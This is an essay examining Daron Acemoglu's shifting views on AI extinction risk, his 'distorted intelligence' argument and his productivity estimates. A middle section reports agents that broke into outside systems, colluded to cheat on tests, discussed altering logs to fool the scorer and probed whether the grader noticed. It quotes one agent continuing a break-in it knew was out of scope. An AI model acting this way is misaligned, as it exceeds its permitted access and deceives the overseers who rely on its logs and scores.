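Acemoglu's first complaint about people who fear extinction was that they thought about it too much and overlooked the damage AI was already doing. In July 2021 he told Washington Post readers that they should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now." He named Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell as people who had warned about superintelligence. He replied briefly that nearly all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and that AI could do nothing close to true reasoning. Scott Alexander quotes the main passages in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*.

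Acemoglu still thought narrow AI was harmful. He called its effect on employment the most ominous, and he also wrote about its use in the surveillance of Uyghurs in China and its damage to democratic debate. He wanted society and government to oversee the technology. He concluded that the first step was to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and recognize the harm AI was already doing.

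### Alexander's reply

Alexander objected that a present danger doesn't rule out a later one. Nobody argues that because climate change is already causing wildfires, it can't cause famine by 2100, or that a bad day for the Dow proves there will be no crash. In the climate case, the damage so far is a reason to expect more.

He also complained that the article contained no argument against superintelligence. This is slightly unfair, because the remark about narrow tasks is an argument about timing. If AI could not reason in 2021 and nobody knew how to make it reason, then superintelligence was probably a long way off. But Acemoglu did not develop the point, and new AI systems could overturn it more easily than anything else in his article.

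Alexander then followed the article's links to see how tangible the present harms were. The best support he found for the claim about jobs was a paper Acemoglu co-wrote. In the newspaper, Acemoglu reported that firms which increased their use of AI by 1 percent cut their hiring by about 1 percent. The paper's findings were more limited. Workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for other jobs as they hired more AI specialists, but Acemoglu and his co-authors found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. So in 2021 the harm he considered most ominous was barely detectable in the statistics, which made it an awkward example for his argument that people should worry about visible harms instead of speculative ones.

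Alexander agreed that the surveillance was real and extremely bad. But he pointed out that electricity also helps a police state, and that it put lamplighters out of work and carried propaganda into homes by radio. Any general-purpose technology makes bad people more efficient. He thought superintelligence would be a different kind of problem because it would be a new actor, with aims that people only partly control. That is a good reason for some people to study it separately, but it doesn't determine how much money or attention the problem should get.

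### Whether the defense needs superintelligence to be unlikely

The best defense of Acemoglu is that legislators have limited attention. They pass few laws about AI, and hearings about extinction take time that could go to wages or surveillance. A defender can add that AI companies benefit when legislators focus on extinction. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI safety research should put the future of work first, describes AI firms as rent-seekers, meaning that they use lobbying and political influence to gain at everyone else's expense. A company that warns of superintelligence is also telling investors and governments that its product is immensely powerful.

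In October 2026 Paul Krugman, another Nobel laureate in economics, made the same point as a joke. In *Hack Apocalypse Now*, Krugman (2026) writes that Anthropic tells him AI may well wipe out the human race, and that this is why he should buy its shares when it goes public. He himself worries about labor, a financial bubble and hackers who use AI. His subtitle, "The dark side of AI is already here," is nearly the same as Acemoglu's headline from five years earlier.

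The argument about motives is a reason to discount what the companies say, but it doesn't weaken the other evidence. A company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one, and most of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey who gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad were not selling shares.

The argument from scarcity is better, and some simple arithmetic shows what it needs. Suppose Congress has time for one AI law this year. A law against present harms would be worth $100 to each American. The alternative is a law that would remove a share r of the risk of extinction, which has probability p. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones used, then Congress should choose the law against present harms when

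$10,000,000 × p × r < $100.

If p is 10 percent, present harms come first only if the other law would remove less than one ten-thousandth of the risk; if p is 0.1 percent, the threshold is one hundredth. Acemoglu's defender therefore doesn't have to claim that superintelligence is unlikely. The defense also works if the danger is serious (p is large) but any law passed today would do almost nothing to reduce it (r is tiny).

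That view was respectable in 2021, when the systems people feared did not exist and nobody could test a safeguard on them. It is harder to hold now that researchers can study misbehaving agents. The defender could also say that the danger is decades away, so Congress can deal with present harms first. This version does depend on Acemoglu's claim about timing.

Neither version supports his advice that everyone should stop worrying about superintelligence. Comparing two laws can help Congress decide how to spend its next hour, and it might well be right to spend it on surveillance. But a few hundred researchers could work on superintelligence without taking much away from anyone else.

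Some evidence also suggests that the two worries don't compete much for the public's attention. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which about 10,800 people read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators' time may be scarcer than readers' concern, so the result doesn't refute the defense. But research on the two worries also overlaps. Alexander mentions research into the inner workings of AI systems, which might explain how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions and might later reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its aims.

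### What he said before the incidents became known

By October 2025 Acemoglu appears to have been willing to support a ban on developing superintelligence, however likely he thought it was. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. News reports named Acemoglu among the Nobel laureates who signed.

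A person can sign such a statement without thinking that superintelligence is close, because considering it the wrong goal is reason enough to oppose the race toward it. Acemoglu plainly considers it the wrong goal. In July 2026 he told Cowen that the attempt to reach AGI through language models was "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources."

In an essay that month for the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, he still called the fear itself a mistake. He noted that many people think AI might exterminate or enslave humanity. According to the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he wanted to calm both the hype and the extreme fear because he thought they were misplaced and led people to develop AI in the wrong way. He argued that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs. He also thinks that human and machine intelligence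 differ in kind. People reason from a few examples and learn from one another, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data, so he thinks it makes more sense to combine the two than to make one imitate the other.

This is mainly an argument about what companies should build, and it gives little reassurance about what they might build anyway. A machine would not have to think like people to overpower them, and if its intelligence were very different from theirs, its behavior could be harder to predict.

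Acemoglu and Cowen, the best-known doubters among economists, recorded a conversation on July 15, 2026, about two weeks before the worst of the agent incidents became public. It appeared on Conversations with Tyler as *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). None of Cowen's questions about AI concerned extinction or loss of control. He asked about productivity, life expectancy, open-source models and the regulation of AI at work, and came closest when he remarked in passing that he rejected "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates."

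But Acemoglu conceded that the models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote his much-debated paper on productivity in 2023 and 2024, and that AI agents had made the future even more uncertain. He would raise his productivity estimates only a little, because useful applications had been slow to follow. An application has to fit into a business before it raises productivity, so slow adoption is a good reason for caution about economic growth, but a much weaker one for caution about how soon superintelligence could arrive, which depends mostly on the models.

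In August, Acemoglu went further in an interview for Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*). He complained about people on the left who still call AI a "stochastic parrot," a machine that strings plausible words together without understanding them. He said that anyone who thinks so must have their head in the sand, and he praised the mathematical proofs that AI was producing. In 2021 he had told readers that AI was nowhere near true reasoning. He may have been right about the systems of that year, but his advice may still have been bad because it concerned a future danger.

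### "Distorted intelligence"

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was training had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gans (2026) recounts in *It’s worse* that hundreds of agents had worked together to cheat on tests. Anthropic's agents had also attacked outside systems.

Acemoglu gave his explanation in a September essay for Project Syndicate. The version that Social Europe printed, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026), begins with the heads of the AI companies, who feared that AI would become both very powerful and badly misaligned and had joined calls to slow its development. He thinks a simpler interpretation is that companies train their models in ways that produce what he calls distorted intelligence. He argues that the models are not too advanced, and he sees no compelling evidence that they would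 escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored."

The explanation starts with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a system according to a score. The score might measure whether users approved of an answer, whether the system finished a task or how well it did on a standard test. A system rewarded for approval learns to flatter, and one rewarded for finishing tasks learns to cheat or to hide its failures.

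Acemoglu finds signs of all this in the Hugging Face case. In one reasoning log, an agent wrote that breaking into an outside system was beyond the intended scope of its work, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic likewise attributed its own incidents to recklessness and the narrow pursuit of a task. Acemoglu compares the companies' methods with those of social media firms, which also pursued fast growth and a few simple metrics, and he expects the same mistakes to do more harm with a technology as capable as AI.

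His second explanation is more speculative, as he acknowledges. Companies keep adjusting the whole of one large model, perhaps first for coding and then for law or mathematics, instead of building a separate model for each kind of work. He suspects that each round of adjustment fits the model too closely to one set of scores and disturbs its behavior elsewhere. The result would be a brittle system that is more likely to fail the more people ask of it, rather than one on its way to superintelligence.

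Experimental evidence supports the idea that narrow training can have wide effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity. It remained capable but had worse aims, so it had not become brittle in the sense Acemoglu means.

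In the essay's best-known image, Acemoglu compares AI to a car. He thinks we may simply have a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, which people should not drive until it is roadworthy. The usual reading of the incident, as he puts it in the Norwegian version, Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), is that we have a supercar with a will of its own, which wants to take the wheel because it drives better than we do.

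People who fear extinction can accept nearly all of this. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has no will of its own either, and is dangerous because it pursues its given goal too well. A poorly controlled system also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Acemoglu has described, in an economist's terms, the same failure that alignment researchers illustrate with the boat that circled for points. He accepts the second of the four steps in the extinction argument, that AI systems can learn aims their makers never intended, but he rejects the conclusion because he expects better training and monitoring to keep people in charge.

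The incident gives that expectation mixed support. Gans writes that OpenAI had no real checks on this kind of cheating, so ordinary supervision might have stopped the agents early. But monitoring is harder when a system has a reason to mislead the people watching it, and these agents had discussed altering the logs of their own activity because they believed the scorer would otherwise fail them. The investigators relied on those same logs.

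Some agents also gave up their own chance of a good result to find out whether the grader would notice the cheating, so that the others would know. This fits badly with an explanation based on narrow scores, because a system that pursued only its own score would not do it. Gans suspects that something in training had enabled the agents to cooperate. Some of the volunteers, however, believed that they had already failed and so had little to lose. Acemoglu's account can explain the cooperation if training rewarded that too, but then the distorted behavior is more organized than a malfunctioning brake.

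In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues that the alarm over the incident was exaggerated. He says that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and he would not call this cheating or hacking. He blames the panic on observers who accepted the industry's stories about powerful agents. He is right about the poor restrictions, but the log that Acemoglu quotes is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake, because the agent recognized that the break-in was out of bounds and recommended continuing.

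Acemoglu proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and AI systems confined to well-defined fields such as legal work. A model that only handles contracts would be a poor tool for attacking a website. Confining a system to programming would help less, because it would still have most of the skills required to break into other people's software. The companies would also have to give up the general models that earn them their money, so they would need a strong reason or a legal requirement to do so.

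### The exchange with Gans

In early October Acemoglu began posting a daily question about AI on Twitter, and Gans answered each one. The first question was whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Acemoglu added that people confuse intelligence with merely autonomous, goal-directed behavior, which plants and insects also show. He wrote that real intelligence is general, holistic and usually well adapted to its surroundings.

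Acemoglu's definition of superintelligence includes balance and good sense, so a badly distorted system can hardly meet it. Such a system could still be dangerous, just as locusts can strip a country's fields without general intelligence. The extinction argument depends on whether a system can achieve its aims against human opposition, and it might do so without balance or good sense.

Gans argued that people don't have to choose between the two descriptions because the paper-clip machine fits both, and he seems clearly right. Acemoglu's essay shows that today's incidents can happen without a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a more capable system trained in the same way would be harmless.

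Acemoglu had written that when people speak of aligning AI with human aims, one should ask "*Which* humans? *Whose* objectives?" Gans agreed. He argued that with AI based on machine learning, a person always chooses what the system is rewarded for, and the people who rate its answers put their own judgment into it. He cited the historian Jill Lepore, who lamented that Anthropic had written a "constitution" for its models without any public convention.

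Gans and Acemoglu disagreed most about the remedy. Gans described Acemoglu's proposal as putting walls around the use of AI, keeping it in safe domains and treating it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. He thought this could probably be done but would be a mistake. He wrote that under such a policy most people would never have come across AI, and the few organizations allowed to use it would do all the experimenting. He acknowledged a personal interest, since the walls would surely have shut out his own AI startup. He also accused Acemoglu of inconsistency, because Acemoglu's latest book criticizes this sort of top-down engineering when governments apply it to people.

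Gans would rather deal with the faults after they appear, the way people deal with each other's. The comparison is reassuring mainly because people are roughly equal in strength. A dishonest employee can't copy himself hundreds of times overnight, and the police who arrest him are about as clever as he is. Dealing with faults afterward also requires that someone is still able to do so after the first bad one.

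Gans had sounded much less relaxed six weeks earlier. He wrote in August that he had always preferred to wait for evidence of serious harm and then act, whereas Acemoglu had been worried enough to want AI slowed down. Acemoglu's model with Lensman had recommended slow adoption for much the same reason. After reading the report on the Hugging Face incident, Gans thought that the evidence had arrived and that "we don’t have good options for dealing with it." The October reply is consistent with that if he now thinks society can act in time, but he doesn't say what the better options are.

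### Who should decide

Acemoglu's second question was about democracy. People often say that AI will transform nearly everything, from jobs to politics, and also that experts should decide how to develop it. He finds the two claims hard to reconcile in a democracy, because he thinks democratic institutions should set the direction of anything that will shape everyone's future.

Acemoglu attributed four arguments to the other side: democracies are too polarized to decide well; most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute; competition between companies, and perhaps between the United States and China, will keep development on a good course; and the people who run the companies are enlightened enough to be trusted within those limits. He found much of this unconvincing. He replied to the first argument that societies can overcome polarization and that big decisions sometimes bring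 them together.

Acemoglu had called for oversight by society and government, and in 2021 Alexander asked how that would restrain the Chinese surveillance state, which is itself a form of government oversight. Acemoglu now specifies that the public must have a voice in the oversight, which partly answers the question. This is a better principle, but it doesn't help people whose government won't give them a voice.

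He wants less regulation than one might expect. He told Cowen that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI systems are good for workers and ban the rest. He thinks change has to start with the stories people tell about AI and the ambitions of those who build it, with public policy in "a supporting role." He told Lichtenberg that state referendums on gay marriage and the grassroots campaign for abortion rights in Ireland were models of how a society can reach agreement. In both cases, he said, many people changed their minds because nobody forced the result on them.

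The process can also be slow. Irish voters put a ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983 and didn't remove it until 2018. A society could work out its views on AI at that pace if takeoff were gradual, but a sudden takeoff would be over before people had begun to debate it. Acemoglu said in August that he was very worried that things wouldn't work out unless people changed course now, but he didn't expect American policy to change radically for two years.

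A democratic debate might also bring back the subject Acemoglu once told people to drop. In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. If he wants citizens to decide what AI is for, he can't easily exclude that concern from the debate.

Acemoglu's worry about concentrated power is close to a worry about existential risk. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that a free society needs decentralization, whereas large language models gather everyone's data into one system. He gave a chance of about 30 percent, a figure he said he was making up, that the companies building these models won't get most of the gains because rivals can copy the models so easily. Cowen asked why the figure wasn't 95 percent, given how cheap open-source models are. If Acemoglu is right and a company or government used AI to make itself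 impossible to remove, humanity might lose its prospects for good without anyone dying. Many writers count such a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. His worry about power is also a reason to prefer specialized models, even if his theory of distorted training is wrong.

### How much of the dismissal remains

In a 2021 newspaper article, Acemoglu told people to stop worrying about superintelligent rogue AI, and in his July essay he still described the extreme fear as misplaced. His September essay largely abandons the 2021 advice. In it, he separates the broad question of whose aims AI serves from "the more urgent challenge of preventing superintelligent rogue AI," and says that both certainly matter. He doesn't say that the Hugging Face incident changed his mind, and his reported signature suggests he may have changed it earlier, but the wording of the September essay is much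 further from the 2021 article than anything in the July one.

Acemoglu has also abandoned the premise that AI can do nothing like reasoning. He still doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, and he still cares most about work and democracy. Those views are reasonable, but a person could hold all of them and still put the risk of extinction at 10 percent.

His remaining argument against extinction is that people will keep control of AI systems if companies train and monitor them better. He does not estimate how likely the companies are to do so. He himself says they have been training their models toward the wrong targets, in a race he calls irresponsible. He also compares them with social media companies, which he thinks still need regulation two decades after they began optimizing for the wrong metrics.

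## Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect on productivity and work

Acemoglu had spent years measuring what happens to workers when firms buy machines. In April 2024 he applied the same methods to AI and estimated that it would raise American productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. The forecast is the most precise part of his case against the hype, but it can't show that AGI is far off, because he assumed that AI would stay close to the abilities researchers had measured in the first experiments with chatbots.

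### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the model Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo, every job consists of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the boss. Software may take over the invoices and leave the rest, so a firm can automate much of its work without eliminating any job titles.

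If an economy has ten tasks that each earn a tenth of all income, and people do six of them, workers get 60 percent of income and the owners of machines get 40. If a machine takes over one of the six tasks, the workers' share drops to 50 percent, which economists call displacement. Output also rises because the machine is cheaper, but workers earn more in total only if output rises by more than 20 percent, since half of 120 is the original 60. If somebody then invents an eleventh task that only people can do, workers have six tasks out of eleven and their share recovers to about 55 percent.

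New tasks are the main reason that two centuries of automation haven't pushed workers' share of income toward zero. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), by Acemoglu and his MIT colleagues David Autor and Simon Johnson, reports that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. American statistical agencies did not recognize data scientists as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 there were 246,000 of them.

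In recent decades, automation has taken over workers' tasks faster than new tasks have appeared. Labor's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. The new work also went to different people. Before 1980, factories and offices that automated old tasks created skilled new ones nearby, such as running computer-controlled machine tools. Afterward, much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree that the displaced workers didn't have.

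### So-so automation

Acemoglu calls the worst kind of automation "so-so automation," which displaces workers while adding little to productivity. His usual example is the self-checkout kiosk. Customers bag groceries no better than clerks did, but the store pays less for the bagging. In MIT News' *Study: Automation drives income inequality*, he calls the kiosk "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device." In the ten-task economy, automation is so-so when output rises by far less than the 20 percent that workers would need to break even.

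A store may replace a clerk with a machine even when the country as a whole loses by it. Suppose the clerk costs $20 an hour and a kiosk that does the same work costs $19. The store saves $1 an hour. If the clerk's best alternative job pays $15, she loses $5 an hour. Total output also falls, because the kiosk uses $19 of resources to replace labor worth $15 elsewhere. Economists call the extra $5 in her old wage a rent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that firms aim automation at the tasks where workers earn such rents.

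MIT Sloan, the university's business school, also gives Acemoglu's example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The plant suffered delays and breakdowns, and Elon Musk later admitted that this was a mistake. The kiosk is more worrying because it works just well enough for the store to keep it, whereas a company usually abandons a machine that doesn't work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure the harm from automation by combining records of machinery, software and robots in 49 industries with the wages of about 500 groups of Americans, sorted by education, age, sex, race and whether they were immigrants. They estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in inequality between these groups from 1980 to 2016, and that it lowered the real wages of men without a high school diploma by 8.8 percent and those of comparable women by 2.3 percent.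 Acemoglu calls the findings controversial because they leave less room for other explanations, such as the decline of unions. These explanations are hard to separate because factories that bought robots often also lost their unions. But even half of the estimated effect would be large, and it came from machines far less capable than today's.

### The calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. He multiplies three numbers:

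- About 20 percent of the economy's work consists of tasks that AI could affect. This comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and GPT-4 judge which tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI in about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues.
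- In the tasks where they use it, firms will save about 14 percent of their costs. In two early experiments, AI helped customer-service agents resolve 14 percent more problems per hour and professionals finish writing assignments 40 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. Since labor makes up a little over half of a task's cost, the total saving is about half of that.

The product is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

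so TFP rises by 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percent a year. GDP rises somewhat more, by 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest in equipment to use with the AI.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimated gain to about 0.55 percent to account for hard tasks. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, where anyone can tell whether the result is right. In a hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the answer depends on the circumstances and there may be no clear record of success to learn from.

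Acemoglu's first draft gave 0.71 percent instead of 0.66. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Cowen warned readers not to mistake this for a yearly figure. He thought 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Both men count as doubters about extinction, but they disagree widely about AI's ordinary economic effects.

The 23 percent is the weakest of the three numbers. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a separate system to do each job. A system that checks loaves, for example, isn't worthwhile for a small bakery. The developer of a general language model spreads the model's cost over millions of customers and thousands of kinds of work, so the share of tasks worth automating may be much higher.

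### Why he can multiply

The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that some tasks take up $4.60 of every $100 the economy spends, and AI makes them 14.4 percent cheaper. That frees 66 cents' worth of workers and machines. In a competitive economy, a dollar's worth of workers and machines produces about a dollar's worth of goods wherever it goes, so the country can make about 0.66 percent more. An economist doesn't need to know where the workers went. If sᵢ is the share of task i in the economy and cᵢ is the cost saving in it, then

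gain in TFP ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

The formula works only for small changes. If costs fall by 0.66 percent, the same resources can produce about 0.66 percent more. But if costs fall by 81 percent, the same resources can produce more than five times as much, while the formula gives a gain of only 81 percent. The shares also change, because a task that becomes nearly free no longer takes up much of the economy. The next table compares the simple product with an exact calculation for an economy that always needs its tasks in the same proportions.

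| Share of the economy where firms use AI | Cost saving there | Gain from the simple product | Gain from the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 20% (every exposed task) | 14.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 426% |

The theorem is adequate for Acemoglu's own inputs. In the last row, output would grow by 18 percent a year for a decade, and the formula would miss most of that growth. But the exact calculation overstates growth there, because it assumes that every displaced worker and machine can move immediately to the work AI can't do. Neither figure is reliable for something like AGI.

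The theorem also assumes that prices reflect true costs, but in the kiosk example they may not. If displaced workers' wages include rents, some of the firms' savings are a transfer from workers to owners, and the formula overstates the gain. So Acemoglu's figure might even be too high for ordinary automation.

### What happens with larger inputs

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on AI-assisted work in consulting, data analysis and management, and applies the results to Acemoglu's formula. The paper assumes that better models will cut the time a task takes by 8 percent a year. It multiplies Acemoglu's share of tasks, 19.9 percent, by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and by labor's share of costs, 57 percent. The result is a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times his estimate.

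Two adjustments remove most of the difference. Someone whose productivity rises by 175 percent finishes a task in 36 percent of the old time, which saves 64 percent of the labor cost. Using that figure, the gain is about 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's condition that using AI must be profitable. If only 23 percent of the exposed tasks meet it, the gain falls to 1.7 percent, or two and a half times his estimate. Overturning his result would therefore require AI to spread to many more tasks, in addition to faster models.

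In another model, *GATE* (2025), the share of tasks that AI can automate rises with computing power until AI can do essentially all of them. Acemoglu's 20 percent would then describe only the situation in 2023. But the curve that connects computing power to tasks is also an assumption, and its simple shape was chosen for convenience. Neither calculation can show whether the share will stay fixed, as Acemoglu assumed, or rise to include nearly every task, as *GATE* assumes.

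*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu promises an estimate of AI's whole effect on the economy but uses a formula that excludes the channels that matter most. He counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. A forecaster who valued electricity only by what it saved on candles would have made the same mistake. Acemoglu could reply that electricity took decades to transform factories and that he forecast only one decade. That is a fair defense of the number, but the word "macroeconomics" in his paper's title still suggests a broader estimate than the one he made.

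### What the estimate can't show about AGI

In early 2025, Acemoglu told Matthew Partridge of the British magazine MoneyWeek that his estimate assumes AI will keep developing as it had for the previous two years. If general intelligence arrived within two or three years, he said, his figures would prove to be "massive underestimates" (*No need to run from the robots*). He made a similar point in June 2026, when he said that really large gains would need "something close to AGI" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

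Both remarks make sense. If huge gains require AGI and AGI isn't coming, there will be no huge gains. But the small estimate doesn't show that AGI isn't coming, because it is small only if we already assume that.

The assumption also means that 0.66 percent is Acemoglu's estimate for the future he considers most likely, not his average expectation across possible futures. Industry insiders he respected had told him that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 10 to 20 percent chance of arriving within five to ten years. If, for illustration, AGI brought the 426 percent gain in the last row of the table, a 10 percent chance of it would make the expected gain 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 426, or about 43 percent. Acemoglu thought the insiders' odds were too high, but even a 1 percent chance would raise the expected gain to about 5 percent. These figures are generous, because an AGI that arrived late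 in the decade would have less time to raise output.

Acemoglu's economic estimates don't support his doubts about AGI, which are based on his view of what AI can do. He told Partridge that he saw no models reasoning at a human level. He told Lichtenberg that current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas across fields, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable. Anyone can check these claims as new models come out.

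### The estimate against the record of 2026

Acemoglu told Partridge that a critic could prove him wrong by finding a much larger cost saving, explaining why AI would affect more than 5 percent of workers, or showing that it would do something revolutionary, such as curing all cancer.

In software, the larger saving has probably arrived. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. If software work makes up 2 percent of the economy and AI eventually halves its cost, that alone would raise productivity by 1 percent, more than Acemoglu's total for every kind of work. The saving may take years to spread because most companies are slower than AI laboratories to change how they work, but the technology it depends on already exists.

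The 5 percent limit has also become harder to defend, partly because of what Acemoglu himself has written. In early 2025 he expected AI to have almost no effect on cleaning and maintenance. A year later, he, Autor and Johnson described an AI assistant that custodians already used, which recommends a product for a grease stain, shows a video of the technique and checks the result by camera. They thought it likely that AI would automate many core roles in customer service, marketing, driving, translation, coding and medical diagnosis. They gave no date, so this doesn't strictly contradict a limit of 5 percent over ten years, but the limit would hold only if most of that work were still not automated well into the 2030s. Acemoglu still repeated his estimates of 5 percent for tasks and 0.55 percent for productivity in June 2026.

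AI's revolutionary discoveries have come in mathematics rather than medicine. Acemoglu admires the proofs, and they fit his distinction between easy and hard tasks. Even a proof that is extremely difficult for people can be easy in his sense, because a computer can check whether it is correct. AI can therefore practice writing proofs in a way that it can't practice managing a school. His distinction has held up, but he underestimated how much demanding intellectual work would count as easy.

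### Productivity statistics

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War and about 0.6 points faster than between the financial crisis and the pandemic. If AI caused all of that 0.6-point difference, it contributed nearly nine times the yearly average Acemoglu estimated. But firms have also been buying a great deal of equipment, which raises output per hour, and total factor productivity (TFP) excludes that effect.

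Productivity grew even faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the government's release gave no detail on the causes, and quarterly figures often fluctuate. In manufacturing, productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent. Labor costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent across the whole sector, which implies that hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent, more slowly than output per hour. If prices did not fall, labor's share of income shrank that quarter. Acemoglu would expect this pattern from automation, though one quarter proves little.

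Acemoglu wrote in his July 2026 essay that AI had not yet appeared in the productivity figures. According to Huxiu's translation, he recalled Robert Solow's 1987 joke that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He also cited Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that could take dictation with 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost no benefit from it for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems.

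These accounts explain adoption well, but they also make productivity statistics a poor guide to what is coming. American productivity growth picked up strongly about eight years after Solow's joke. If a working technology can go twenty years without showing up in the figures, the lack of a visible effect from AI today is no evidence about whether a laboratory is close to AGI. Capable AI agents might also shorten the delay, since they can do some of the tedious work of fitting new software to old systems.

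### Evidence on jobs

The best studies of AI's effect on employment so far disagree less than they seem to. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT came out, even in occupations that had adopted chatbots quickly, and they could rule out an average change in earnings of more than about 1 percent. This is what one would expect from Acemoglu's model.

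In the same year, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Technology companies were cutting back for other reasons at the time, but the gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm. Both findings can be true, because an average across all workers can hide a large loss among the few looking for their first job, and a firm that wants fewer people often stops hiring before it fires anyone.

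Both studies also predate the agents of 2026, so neither can show how AI that works on its own for hours affects employment. But they do weaken a claim Acemoglu made to Partridge in early 2025, that the affected tasks were spread across so many places and occupations that AI was unlikely to devastate any one group the way robots had devastated men without college degrees. Young graduates may turn out to be such a group. By June 2026 he was asking, hypothetically, what would happen to democracy if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates couldn't find work. He told Lichtenberg that where this had happened before, "you've had revolutions," but admitted he had no idea how social media would change the outcome.

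Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) explains that Acemoglu considers so-so automation worse than AI that takes everyone's job, because the more powerful AI would at least make the economy far more productive. This is sensible as a comparison of two labor markets, since a rich country can support people without work if its politics allow. But it depends on the AI staying under its owners' control, and the people who fear extinction don't accept that premise.

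### AI and the loss of shared knowledge

Acemoglu's newest worry is that AI could be too good. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a society in which people need two kinds of knowledge to make a decision. An investor, for example, has to understand how stocks and bonds work in general, as well as her own income and tolerance for risk. People usually learn both kinds together, and some of what they learn becomes shared knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes his own software, and he helps thousands of other people if he posts the solution online.

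People get little reward when what they learn helps others, so they already learn less than would be best for everyone. An AI agent that recommends the right investment or fixes a software bug removes much of a person's own reason to learn. People then make better decisions today, but the stock of knowledge they share stops growing.

Suppose for illustration that a community has 100 units of general knowledge, that a tenth goes out of date every year, and that people's learning adds 10 units a year, so the stock is stable. If AI halves the amount people learn, learning adds only 5 units a year and the stock falls toward 50. But people also gain less from learning when there is less general knowledge to build on, so they learn even less. Below some threshold, the stock can fall to zero. In the model, even excellent personal advice is then useless because nobody has the background to apply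 it.

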